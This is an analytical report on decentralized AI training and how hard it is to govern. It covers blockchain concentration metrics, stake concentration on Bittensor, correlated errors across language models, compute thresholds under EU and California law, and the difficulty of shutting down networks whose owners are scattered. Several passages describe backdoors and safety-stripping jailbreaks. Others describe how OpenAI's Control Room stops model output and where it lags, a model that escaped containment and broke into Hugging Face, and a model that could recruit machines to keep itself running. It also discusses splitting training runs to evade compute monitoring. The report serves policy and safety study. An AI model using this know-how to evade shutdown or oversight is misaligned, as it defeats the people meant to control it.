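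Across all the networks that Kiffer and colleagues mapped, more than half of the active addresses were in the United States and Germany. They also measured concentration by hosting network, using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). Solana was among the more concentrated and Bitcoin among the least. Solana's concentration is higher because its validators need powerful machines and mostly rent them in data centers. The method misses machines behind firewalls, and earlier research estimated that Bitcoin has twice as many of those as reachable machines.

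Independent operators often use the same few hosting companies, which can switch off their machines even though they cannot vote with their coins. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) cites research that found this concentration among ordinary websites, and applies the HHI to the servers that provide tools to AI agents.

### Bittensor, an AI network that pays in tokens

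Bittensor is a network that pays people in its own token, TAO, for AI work such as generating text or images. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), Bittensor had 128 subnets in March 2026, each a market for one kind of task with up to 256 participants. Miners do the work and validators score it. Of a subnet's new tokens, 41 percent go to its miners, 41 percent to its validators, and 18 percent to its owner.

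Validators' scores count in proportion to their stake. For each miner, the software finds the highest score that validators with at least half of the stake support, and lowers any higher scores to that level. Validators with a majority of the stake can therefore reduce any miner's pay to nothing. A miner that earns nothing has little reason to stay in the network, although the validators cannot take over its computer.

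*Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025), the most recent scholarly study of Bittensor's concentration, covers 121,567 wallets in 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets were enough for a majority.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the wallet totals seem to include many wallets that had already left. Some subnets in the study had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, far more than can take part at once. In a subnet with 20,000 wallets, 1 percent is 200 wallets, which could be most of the active participants. In a separate, clearer test using daily, weekly and monthly snapshots, Lui and Sun found that about 1 to 2 percent of wallets were typically enough for a majority, or roughly three to five wallets in a full subnet of 256.

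The HHI also suggests a small group, but a less extreme one. The median HHI for stake was 0.089, equivalent to about 11 equal holders. That is very few for a network that compares itself to Bitcoin, although a market with the same score counts as unconcentrated on the antitrust scale that Lui and Sun quote, which is meant for judging competition between firms.

Earnings were also more closely tied to stake than to quality. Among miners, reward had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with stake but only 0.1 to 0.3 with the score for trustworthy work, where 1 is a perfect positive correlation.

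Lui and Sun counted wallets, so they could not tell when one owner held several. Stake in a validator's wallet may also belong to delegators, who can move it elsewhere. The data end the day before a major upgrade changed how the network values its subnets, so the study may not describe Bittensor today. Both researchers work for FLock.io, another decentralized-AI company, which could benefit from criticism of the market leader. But they used public records, so others can check their results.

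They propose ignoring the part of any wallet's stake that exceeds the 88th percentile. Applied to past data, this cap raised the share of wallets needed for a majority to about 20 percent. But there was no cap when the data were recorded, so holders had no reason to try to avoid one. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) shows that a large holder can defeat voting rules of this kind by splitting coins among many wallets, and that deposits and waiting periods only make this more expensive. Bittensor limits the number of places in each subnet, which would make splitting harder, but a cap would probably still help much less than it did in the test.

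### Why open networks that pay stay unequal

Kwon, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains*, argue that this problem is built into open networks that reward participants. They call a network (m, ε, δ)-decentralized if it meets two requirements:

- At least m separate participants run nodes.
- The richest participant has at most 1 + ε times as much power as the participant at the δ-th percentile.

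In full decentralization, m is large and both ε and δ are 0, so all participants have the same power. A participant's power includes any resources that others have delegated to it, so a mining pool's operator has a lot of power and the pool's members have none.

Kwon and colleagues show that the requirements for reaching this state conflict. A network has to pay enough nodes to attract m participants and gradually narrow the gap between rich and poor, without giving people a reason to pool their resources or pose as several participants.

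Suppose Ana has 100 units of computing power and Ben has 1. If rewards follow the square root of a node's power, Ana earns 10 and Ben earns 1. Ben's reward is larger relative to what he has, so reinvesting it would let him catch up. But Ana can divide her power among 100 nodes with 1 unit each and earn 100. A rule that favored large nodes would remove this incentive but encourage people to pool their power. For example, if rewards followed the square of a node's power, two people with 1 unit each would earn a total of 2 separately and 4 together.

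Only one kind of rule avoids both problems:

profit of a node = F × its power

where F depends only on the total power in the network. Under this rule, Ana and Ben grow at the same average rate. If both grow by 10 percent, Ana has 110 units and Ben has 1.1, so she is still 100 times richer.

Kwon and colleagues prove that luck, which partly determines rewards, is very unlikely to close a large gap in power. In one of their calculations, the participant at the δ-th percentile starts with a ten-thousandth of the richest participant's power, and the chance that the two ever become equal is below about 1 in 100,000. A real Bitcoin pool had an even larger gap, with the miner at the 15th percentile holding about a seventy-thousandth of the largest miner's power.

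A network could avoid this problem if running several nodes cost one person more than it would cost several people to run one node each. Ana would then have no reason to split up her power. Requiring an entry fee or a puzzle for each node would not achieve this, because the requirement would be the same for each of Ana's nodes as for anyone else's. The network has to know which nodes belong to the same person, so it again needs the trusted authority that Douceur described. Systems that try to issue one credential per person, for example by scanning irises, could help, but *Concave is the New Linear* points out that they work only if buying up credentials costs more than control of the network is worth.

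The argument depends on the assumptions that participants care only about profit, all reinvest the same share of it, and start with very unequal resources. Volunteers who lend their computers to a cause they believe in may not behave this way. But removing the money would not guarantee equality. Halpin (2020), in *Deconstructing the Decentralization Trilemma*, notes that BitTorrent developed "super-nodes", well-connected machines that are always online and in effect act as servers.

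The title of Kwon and colleagues' paper also claims more than the theorem proves. The theorem shows that near-equality is extremely unlikely, not that it is impossible, and safety requires much less than near-equality. Suppose 500 owners each hold between 0.02 and 0.5 percent of a network. The richest may hold 25 times as much as the poorest, but at least 67 owners would still have to combine their holdings to pass one third of the network. The theorem does not rule out such a network, and it is compatible with the rising entropy that Ju and colleagues found in most blockchains.

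Costs can widen the gap more than the proportional rule alone would. A Solana validator pays about the same to vote whether its stake is large or small, but its income rises with its stake. Sokoto and colleagues found that 78 percent of the validators that left were losing money at the time.

### Many owners with the same flaw

In March 2022, hackers stole more than $625 million from Ronin. Ju and colleagues report that the hackers compromised five validators through a single vulnerability. Someone who only counted validators would have expected the theft to require five separate break-ins.

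The Nakamoto coefficient and the HHI both treat each owner as a separate unit and leave out the chance that owners will fail together. Szeląg and colleagues similarly criticize such measures for covering what participants hold but not how they depend on one another. Shared software, which Buterin warned about, is one such dependence. In 2018, a few Bitcoin developers quietly fixed a bug that could have disabled the entire network, regardless of who owned its machines.

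Separate copies of an open-weight model (case E) share the same weaknesses. Suppose three owners each run a model that is wrong in 10 percent of cases, and they decide by majority vote. If the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong in 2.8 percent of cases. If all three run the same model and it errs on the same cases each time, the majority is still wrong in 10 percent, so voting does not reduce the error rate. A backdoor, or a prompt that gets around the model's safety training, could also work on every copy that its owner has not altered.

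Using different models reduces shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

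Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, made more similar errors. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. An organization that buys the best model from each of three developers may therefore get less variety than one that buys weaker models.

Some of this agreement may come from the tests. Certain wrong answers are tempting to anyone, so random choice is a low baseline. If the answer key has mistakes, good models will agree on the right answer and the study will count it as a shared error. Such mistakes would make up a larger share of the most accurate models' recorded errors, which could explain part of the trend.

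Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated employers that use language models to rank applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. All the employers used the same job description, and some applicants presumably fit it poorly, so not every rejection was an error. Still, an applicant whom one model wrongly rejects has a worse chance with the other employers than if their rankings were independent.

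Shared errors also make one model less reliable as a check on another. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overrated the less accurate ones because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given the same answers. A network that uses an outside firm's model as a monitor could have this problem even if the firm is completely independent.

How much models agree depends on the task. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the models had to choose a candidate, the errors of these three matched more than 75 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When models could decline to choose, their errors matched less often than chance would predict. Newer models may differ, so anyone relying on several models to catch one another's mistakes should test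 those models on the intended task.

The concentration measures can partly account for machines running the same model if the analyst groups machines by model instead of by owner. In the seven-owner example, suppose the 30 percent owner, the 15 percent owner and one of the 10 percent owners run one model, the 25 percent owner and one of the 5 percent owners run a second, and the other two run a third. The models then have shares of 55, 30 and 15 percent, so the index rises from 2,000 to 4,150. The coefficient for a majority falls from 2 to 1 because the first model runs on more than half of the machines, all of which a flaw in that model would affect.

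Even these figures assume that the three models fail independently. A direct test would give all seven owners' systems the same difficult inputs and record how often systems on more than half of the machines fail at once.

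## What laws and compute oversight assume

The main laws on large AI models apply when the computation used to train a model passes a set amount, regardless of how many people own the machines. They put duties on whoever trained or released the model. To enforce them, a regulator has to find large training runs, measure them and identify someone responsible, which is harder when the machines are spread across many sites or owners.

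### Why computing power seemed governable

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that computing power, or "compute", is easier to govern than the other things AI developers need, such as data, algorithms and skilled people. They pointed to four properties:

- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, even before cooling, and sits in a large building that needs permits and a power supply.
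- It is excludable. Whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Nobody can do this with a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and network connections.
- It comes from few suppliers. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center graphics chips.

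Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. Four of the nineteen, including Heim and Anderljung, summarize the paper in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, where they call suspicion of bias toward AI developers "healthy".

Officials may not detect a training run even when it takes place in one building. Sastry and colleagues note that someone could put a data center underground or inside another industrial site. Finding the building does not reveal what its chips are computing, so officials need the owner to report it.

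The four properties are most useful for overseeing training, because running a model takes far less hardware. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) estimates that a leading model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI.

### What each kind of spreading weakens

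Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that training across many data centers could make large runs harder to detect. They did not distinguish training across one company's sites from training across machines with many owners, so most entries in this table are inferences from how the two kinds of training work.

| Property | Multi-site training by one company | Multi-party training |
|---|---|---|
| Detectable | Weakened: each site is smaller and less distinctive | Weakened for the machines, but an open run has to advertise for participants |
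| Excludable | Unchanged: one company, or whoever rents it the chips, can still cut them off | Weakened: cutting off one owner leaves the others |
| Quantifiable | Slightly weakened: the company knows the total, but no single site's records show it | Weakened: the chips are just as easy to measure, but perhaps nobody has the total |
| Few suppliers | Unchanged | Unchanged |

For the largest companies, distributing a training run makes it only slightly harder to detect in practice. Epoch AI's sketch of a 10-gigawatt run spread across 23 sites works out to an average of about 435 megawatts per site. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide were in the 100-megawatt class in 2023, so each of the 23 sites would still stand out.

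Open networks are also easy to notice because their developers have to publicize them. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, for example, needed strangers to join. A closed group of owners could avoid publicity, but many people would have to keep the secret.

Supplier concentration is the most reliable of these assumptions, because the same few factories make the chips whoever buys them. But most of the machines in the Pluralis run used consumer graphics cards, and Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving consumer hardware out of compute controls as far as possible, to protect privacy. Controls designed this way would largely exempt a network of home computers. That does little harm while such networks are small but would matter more if they grew.

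Some rules and proposals also assume that large training runs need fast connections. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had networks faster than 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Heim and colleagues describe a possible chip that could connect at high speed to only a few others, which would make very large training runs difficult.

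Low-communication training undermines both ideas, regardless of who owns the machines. In Google's four-region run, the links between regions were far slower than the order's 100-gigabit figure, although the chips within each region still needed fast links. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could instead focus on a chip's memory speed and the connections inside a single machine.

### The EU and California thresholds

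The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models, meaning models that can competently do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test: a model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

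Stricter duties apply above 10²⁵ operations, where the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses a systemic risk. The provider must also evaluate the model, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which has the official text, still gave this figure after the amendments of July 2026. The Commission can change the figure and can designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk.

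California's law, SB 53, has a higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Developers above the threshold must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions.

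| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| What counts | The "cumulative amount of computation" used to train the model | The original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes |
| Who is responsible | The provider | The "frontier developer" |
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | In effect since January 2026 |

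Another law firm, Orrick, summarizes what counts in California in *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). In the EU, the total covers computation across several training activities and methods, according to a recital (an explanatory note in the law) reprinted by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the date when the Commission's power to enforce the rules and issue fines began, and adds that providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

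The two laws define the responsible party differently. Under the EU Act, a provider is a person or organization that develops a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, even for free. In California, a frontier developer is someone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a model above the threshold, whether or not they release it.

California has extra requirements for large frontier developers, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes as those whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it, according to the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). This part of the law therefore groups entities under common control, but it totals their revenue rather than their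 computation.

### The thresholds applied to three cases

If the company in case A performs 4 × 10²⁵ operations at each of its three data centers to train one model, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. That is above both thresholds, although no single site passes California's. Both laws count the computation used to train a model, and neither definition ties the count to a site, so the wording strongly suggests that the three sites should be added together. Whether it owns or rents the chips, the company is clearly the developer under California's law, and it is the provider under the EU's if it releases the model there.

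In case C, volunteers supply the machines, but one firm starts and directs the run. The firm has "initiated the training", so it would count as the frontier developer if the run passed 10²⁶ operations. It would also be the provider in the EU if it released the model there. A court would probably reject the argument that each volunteer "trained" the model too, because the same reasoning would make a cloud company a frontier developer whenever a customer trained a large model on its chips.

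California's stricter tier would probably not apply to such a firm, even if its model passed the threshold. Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that the six most prominent startups working on decentralized training had raised a total of about $145 million. Although funding is different from revenue, this suggests that these companies were far below $500 million in annual revenue.

The definitions work badly for Case D. If 3,000 tenants split the same run equally, each performs 4 × 10²² operations, which is below even the EU's test for a general-purpose model. Gossip training also leaves each peer with slightly different weights, so a regulator would first have to decide whether there was one model or 3,000.

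Every peer's model incorporates training done by all the others, so each version would arguably pass the EU threshold. Only peers who released their versions would then be providers. If all 3,000 did, there could be 3,000 providers required to assess systemic risks, though few would have the means. In California, a person who proposed the run might count as having initiated it. If no one person proposed it, each peer could point out that its own share of the training was a tiny fraction of the threshold. All of this is inference, and a court could decide differently.

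No real run has yet raised these difficulties, because the known runs are too small and have identifiable organizers. Covenant-72B, the largest, would have needed about 21 times as much computation to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about 208 times as much to reach California's. It did meet the EU's test for a general-purpose model, but its developers released the weights under an open license, which may exempt them from some documentation duties.

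Consilience, the Nous Research model, also exceeded 10²³ operations. But it scored no better than chance on a general knowledge exam, and the Commission's guidelines allow exceptions for models that cannot perform a wide range of tasks. INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B were below 10²³ operations.

### Work split below a reporting limit

Splitting a run among sites does not remove a developer's duties under either law, but it can make a violation harder to discover, because regulators mostly rely on developers to report their own computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that none of the EU, the UK, or the US under the Biden order had an independent technical way to check that the reported figures were accurate and that no runs had been left out.

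Customer checks at data centers are meant to help with this, but they usually have a compute threshold of their own. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required data centers to identify any customer who used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill. Ball's argument in Hyperdimensional that splitting a run defeats compute thresholds is strong against this kind of threshold, which counts one customer's compute at one data center, but weaker against the EU and California thresholds, which count the total compute used to train a model. Ball also wrote that leading companies were not the main worry, since they had little reason to hide their runs.

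Kryś and colleagues examined how to detect compute structuring, their term for dividing a run among several cloud companies. They think officials might recognize such a run from how much data a group of machines sends and which addresses it communicates with, if the cloud companies shared information. In 2025, they judged that customer checks and monitoring were developing too slowly to deal with the risk, though they were unsure how likely anyone was to try compute structuring.

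Monitoring within a single cloud company is more advanced. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that programs can distinguish AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, using signals such as power consumption and network traffic. Accuracy drops when the work is divided among providers, and nobody has systematically tested the programs against customers who try to evade them.

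Cloud records also cover only rented machines. They would not show models that a company trains in its own data centers or that volunteers train at home, so they would miss much of cases A and C even if cloud companies cooperated better.

In the MIRI paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concludes that new training methods could let developers train leading models without a large data center, so regulators need ways to detect and prevent illicit training runs on scattered hardware.

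### Who would have to cooperate

Rahman recommends whistleblower programs, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and computing power of clusters. Barnett adds monitoring by internet service providers. The table lists these with two older proposals, customer checks and meters in chips. The last column is partly inferred from what each measure would need.

| Response | What it would reveal or limit | Who must cooperate |
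|---|---|---|
| Chip registry or tracking | Where AI chips are and who has them | Chipmakers, resellers, owners and the countries where chips end up |
| Limits on unmonitored clusters | The size of the models that small sites could train | Owners of clusters near the limit, and inspectors |
| Customer checks with shared records | One customer's use of several cloud companies | Competing cloud companies, often in different countries |
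| Whistleblower programs | Runs that insiders know about | Employees or participants, and an agency that protects them |
| Forensic accounting | Large purchases of chips or electricity | Sellers, banks and auditors |
| Network monitoring | Suspicious traffic between sites | Internet service providers |
| Meters built into chips | The number of operations each chip performs | Chip designers, and owners who would have to replace older chips |

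Chip tracking is the most promising response to both kinds of spreading because it depends on there being few suppliers. A registry that records every chip as it leaves the factory works the same way whether one company or a thousand people buy the chips. In the United States, the Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorized locations. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reports that the bill was still going through Congress in April 2026, and argues that controls on chips and hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

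A registry started now would miss many chips already in use. Barnett expects new production to be much easier to track than chips already sold, especially smuggled ones, which leave few records. Some governments may also refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military data centers. Under an international agreement, each country would have to convince its rivals that it had no large hidden stock, which is harder than keeping an accurate domestic count.

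The memory limit would apply to unmonitored clusters. It is presumably meant to restrict model size, since a site training its own copy of a model needs enough memory to hold it. If the limit did not work well enough, Barnett suggests reducing the permitted size of unmonitored clusters. But each reduction would subject more owners to monitoring, including universities and small firms whose work has nothing to do with training dangerous models, and would make inspections more intrusive.

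Customer checks are technically simple for one cloud company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal in which the company adds up a customer's chip-hours and raises a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Adding up chip-hours across rival companies is mostly a legal and commercial problem, because each would have to disclose how much its customers use, and a company in a country outside the agreement could decline.

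Whistleblower programs need no new hardware, and they suit case A well because many employees know about a large training run. SB 53 already extends whistleblower protections, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes. These protections add less in an open network, where outsiders can already see that the run exists, but they would be more useful if a closed group of owners tried to train a model in secret.

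Meters in chips would give the most direct count, but they are years away. The counters already in Nvidia's H100 chips are for finding faults, and someone with access to the chip's software could tamper with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, followed by another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work started at the end of 2026, secure meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Each meter would show only one chip's work, so in case D someone would still have to establish which chips had been training the same model before adding up their readings.

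Barnett's own plan goes well beyond these measures. It would prohibit training above a threshold, move all large clusters into monitored data centers and restrict research, including work on distributed training, that makes the threshold less effective. One way to enforce the research restrictions would be to track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. Barnett says governments may eventually want this plan and should keep it possible, but it shows how far oversight might have to extend if scattered machines could train dangerous models.

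### Mueller's objection and the number of chips

In *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) argues that efforts to govern AI have the wrong target. Mueller considers "AI" a misleading label for new uses of computing devices, networks, data and software. On this view, no clear line separates AI from the rest of computing, so governing AI means governing nearly all of it: chips, cloud companies, the internet, data and software. Mueller argues that such controls would harm free expression and open competition, that no single state has authority over the whole system, and that some proposals would require "extraordinary centralizations of power".

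This objection is strongest for models that people already have. Sastry and colleagues report that researchers removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat with $200 and one graphics chip. To prevent this by controlling hardware, a government would have to watch ordinary computers. The responses to scattered training also move in the direction Mueller warns about, because they lower the limit on clusters and put internet providers and researchers under scrutiny. Heim and colleagues share part of this concern, writing that "some things are better ungoverned".

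The objection is weaker for the largest training runs. Ordinary computing rarely needs tens of thousands of specialized chips working on one task. Sastry and colleagues argue that these chips are a small and distinct part of computer hardware. Governments can regulate their sale without regulating laptops, as the United States has done with exports to China.

Spreading the machines out also does not reduce how many a developer needs. Kryś and colleagues stress that low-communication training changes how developers can use compute but does not let them use less, and experiments suggest that dividing a training run usually takes somewhat more. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest cloud companies to keep their lead, partly because those companies can adopt any useful method developed on the open networks.

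At its peak, the volunteer network Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics chips. A volunteer network of the same speed would take about 48 days to pass the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about 16 months to pass California's, even if every chip did useful work the whole time. Kryś and colleagues caution that training a model is a very different task from simulating proteins, so a real network of the same size would probably be slower.

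The reply holds only for a limited time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. Sastry and colleagues answer that the most capable models will still need the most compute, so regulators can keep watching the few developers who build them. That works for risks that only the newest models pose. If a particular ability is dangerous no matter who has it, the number of people who can afford to train a model with it will grow each year, even if methods for spreading out the work don't improve.

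## Arguments about shutdown and concentrated power

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI system after certain incidents. A company that controls all its machines could carry out such an order, but a network of independent owners may have nobody who could. Long named this the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the main danger of decentralized training, but still prefers such training to leaving the most powerful models with a few companies.

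### A halt under one company's control

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, describes how the company tries to keep its most advanced models from doing harm. While a model is still in research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring it, because the company does not think training alone can yet make a model safe. OpenAI can also stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, using the system described in its *Control Room*.

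OpenAI's Control Room can stop a job, which may be a training run, a test or a group of agents. A job needs permission to get output from a model, and the software that runs the model refuses requests from jobs that Control Room has marked as stopped. This refusal can be delayed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 explains in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) that the software stores permissions for a short time instead of checking them afresh for every request.

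According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026), the check takes place where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the most advanced models stop producing output for research jobs until it works again.

Using this design would make a peer-to-peer network less independent. Every machine would need permission from a common server, and whoever ran that server could stop the network. The machines' owners could also remove the check from their own copies of the software.

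Central control does not guarantee that a shutdown will work. In September 2026, an automatic shutdown at OpenAI failed, and a run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an off switch works only if people recognize the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Control Room mostly helps with the tracing, and only for research jobs, since OpenAI has separate arrangements for withdrawing its public products. Control Room also can't undo what a model has already done elsewhere. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model broke into Hugging Face's systems, and halting the model would not have repaired them.

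### Long's argument step by step

Long works at Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B. The company would benefit if people came to see its kind of training as safe, which is a reason to examine Long's reassurances closely. Long's warning about shutdown deserves more trust because it runs against the company's interest.

Long proposed a system called Protocol Learning in December 2024. It would work as follows:

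1. Many owners lend machines to train one model, and each earns a share of the model in proportion to the computation contributed.
2. The network divides the model into pieces and keeps several copies of each piece on different machines, so that no owner ever has the whole model.
3. After training, the model runs only inside the network, and users need a credential to send it requests. Owners receive credentials for their work and can pass them on to others.
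4. Income from users rewards the owners and attracts more machines.

The No-Off Problem follows from this design. Each owner can withdraw only their own machines, and the model keeps running as long as the remaining machines can hold one full set of pieces. If the model is valuable, owners lose money by leaving and newcomers have a reason to join. Long adds that a model able to influence people could recruit more machines for itself, even if it had no goals or awareness. If the model ran in a company's data centers instead, a small number of people could cut the power.

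Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the usual arguments that malfunctioning AI agents would be hard to shut down need substantial further assumptions and evidence to support fears of an existential catastrophe. Long's argument also needs further assumptions, such as that a network could train a model dangerous enough to matter, but it does not require the model to resist shutdown. A model that only answered questions could be just as hard to stop if its owners wanted the income.

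### How many owners would have to leave

Long writes that "all participants must agree to pull compute power" within a short time. This overstates the difficulty, because the network fails as soon as nobody holds one of the pieces. Suppose a model has eight pieces with ten copies of each, on 80 machines with 80 different owners. If the owners decide independently and everyone who is leaving does so at the same moment, the chances of a shutdown are:

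| Chance that each owner leaves | Chance that some piece has no holder |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 90% | 97% |

Leaving slowly is much less effective, because the network can give a missing piece to one of the remaining machines. If each machine can hold only one piece, 73 of the 80 owners would have to leave before too few machines remained. A campaign that persuaded 80 percent of the owners to quit on the same day would probably succeed, but persuading 90 percent to quit over a month would leave eight machines, which is just enough.

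An official who knew where the pieces were would need to reach only the ten owners who held the same piece. But *Unextractable Protocol Models*, a later paper by Long and others at Pluralis, describes a network that assigns the pieces at random and does not reveal which piece a machine is getting. This protects the model from theft and makes a targeted shutdown harder.

Owners would probably not act together in time. An owner who thinks the model is dangerous gives up income by leaving and achieves almost nothing unless many others leave too. If the network divides a fixed income among its members, each departure makes staying more profitable. Solana lost nearly half its validators in about 15 months and kept running.

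Most of the validators that left Solana were losing money, which suggests that making participation unprofitable may be a more practical way to stop a network than reaching every owner. A government might be able to ban the sale of credentials, or put pressure on the exchanges where owners turn their earnings into ordinary money. A few dozen parties or fewer often control existing networks, so officials may not have to deal with thousands of people. Long's problem fully applies only to a network that is as decentralized as its designers hope. Pluralis-8B was not that decentralized, since the company could have ended the run itself.

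Long also suggests that outsiders could sabotage a dangerous training run by repeatedly joining and contributing bad updates until training failed. This could work if the network checks only some updates and punishes cheating by taking a deposit, because a government could afford to lose many deposits. It would not work if the network could easily check every update, and Long thinks that physical action, such as disrupting communications, might then be the only option. Better defenses against sabotage therefore also remove a way to stop a dangerous run. Sabotage is a poor safeguard in any case, since a competitor could use it against a harmless model, and it does not change the weights of a model whose training is over.

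### Whether split weights stay split

If nobody can put the pieces together, shutting down the network ends all use of the model. But in case D, every peer keeps a working copy. Long wants to keep the pieces apart for a commercial reason. Anyone who had the whole model could run it more cheaply in a data center, and the owners would lose the income that made them join.

Dividing the model is not enough to prevent this, because an attacker can leave and rejoin under new names until they have collected every piece. *Unextractable Protocol Models* proposes changing the pieces regularly so that those collected at different times do not fit together. Suppose one piece ends by multiplying its signals by a matrix V, and the next begins by multiplying them by a matrix U. The machines choose a random matrix T and make two replacements:

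V → V T

U → T⁻¹ U

The two changes cancel out, since V T T⁻¹ U = V U, so the whole model gives the same answers. The machines then discard T. An old version of the first piece no longer works with a new version of the second, because the old one lacks the changes made since. In tests on models with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights, 10,000 such changes had almost no effect on the models' predictions. Making one every 30 seconds during use increased response time by 3 percent.

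For a model with S pieces and R copies of each, the paper estimates an attacker's chance of collecting a matching set during t changes as

(t − 2) × (3pR)ˢ

where p is the attacker's share of the machines. Take an attacker with 10 of 10,000 machines, and a model with eight pieces and ten copies of each. Without the changes, the attacker could expect to have every piece after about 100 steps, or 50 minutes at one step every 30 seconds. With them, the chance of success is below one in a million even after a million changes, which would take almost a year.

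With 100 copies of each piece instead of ten, the formula gives a number above 1, so the attacker would almost certainly succeed. The researchers acknowledge that R has to stay small. But extra copies let a network grow and survive when owners leave, so they make the network harder to stop but the model easier to steal, unless the network also divides the model into more pieces.

The formula also assumes that attackers control only a small share of the machines. Eight owners who held the eight different pieces at the same time could pool them. Random assignment makes a small group unlikely to hold all eight, but a large group of colluding owners would have a good chance.

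A thief with mismatched pieces could also repair them with further training. In the paper's tests, this took at least 60 percent of the tokens needed to train the model from scratch. That falls short of the standard Long set in 2024, that extracting a usable model should take more computation than training a new one. If training cost $100 million, the repair might cost at least $60 million, saving the thief up to $40 million. That cost would stop most individuals but not a government or a large company.

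### Why Long expects less risk overall

Long argues that Protocol Learning would still make advanced AI safer than it is when a few companies control it, partly because the process would be open. Companies keep their training data and methods secret, so users can't tell whether a model has hidden harmful behavior. In Protocol Learning, the data, the algorithms and any changes to them would be public, which Long claims removes this risk entirely.

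That claim is too strong. In the pipeline experiment by Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, one hostile participant planted a backdoor by altering its own stage of the model. Publishing the training data would not have exposed the backdoor, because no one can tell from the data whether every machine followed the training procedure. Splitting the weights also prevents outside researchers from examining the whole model, though they could still test its answers.

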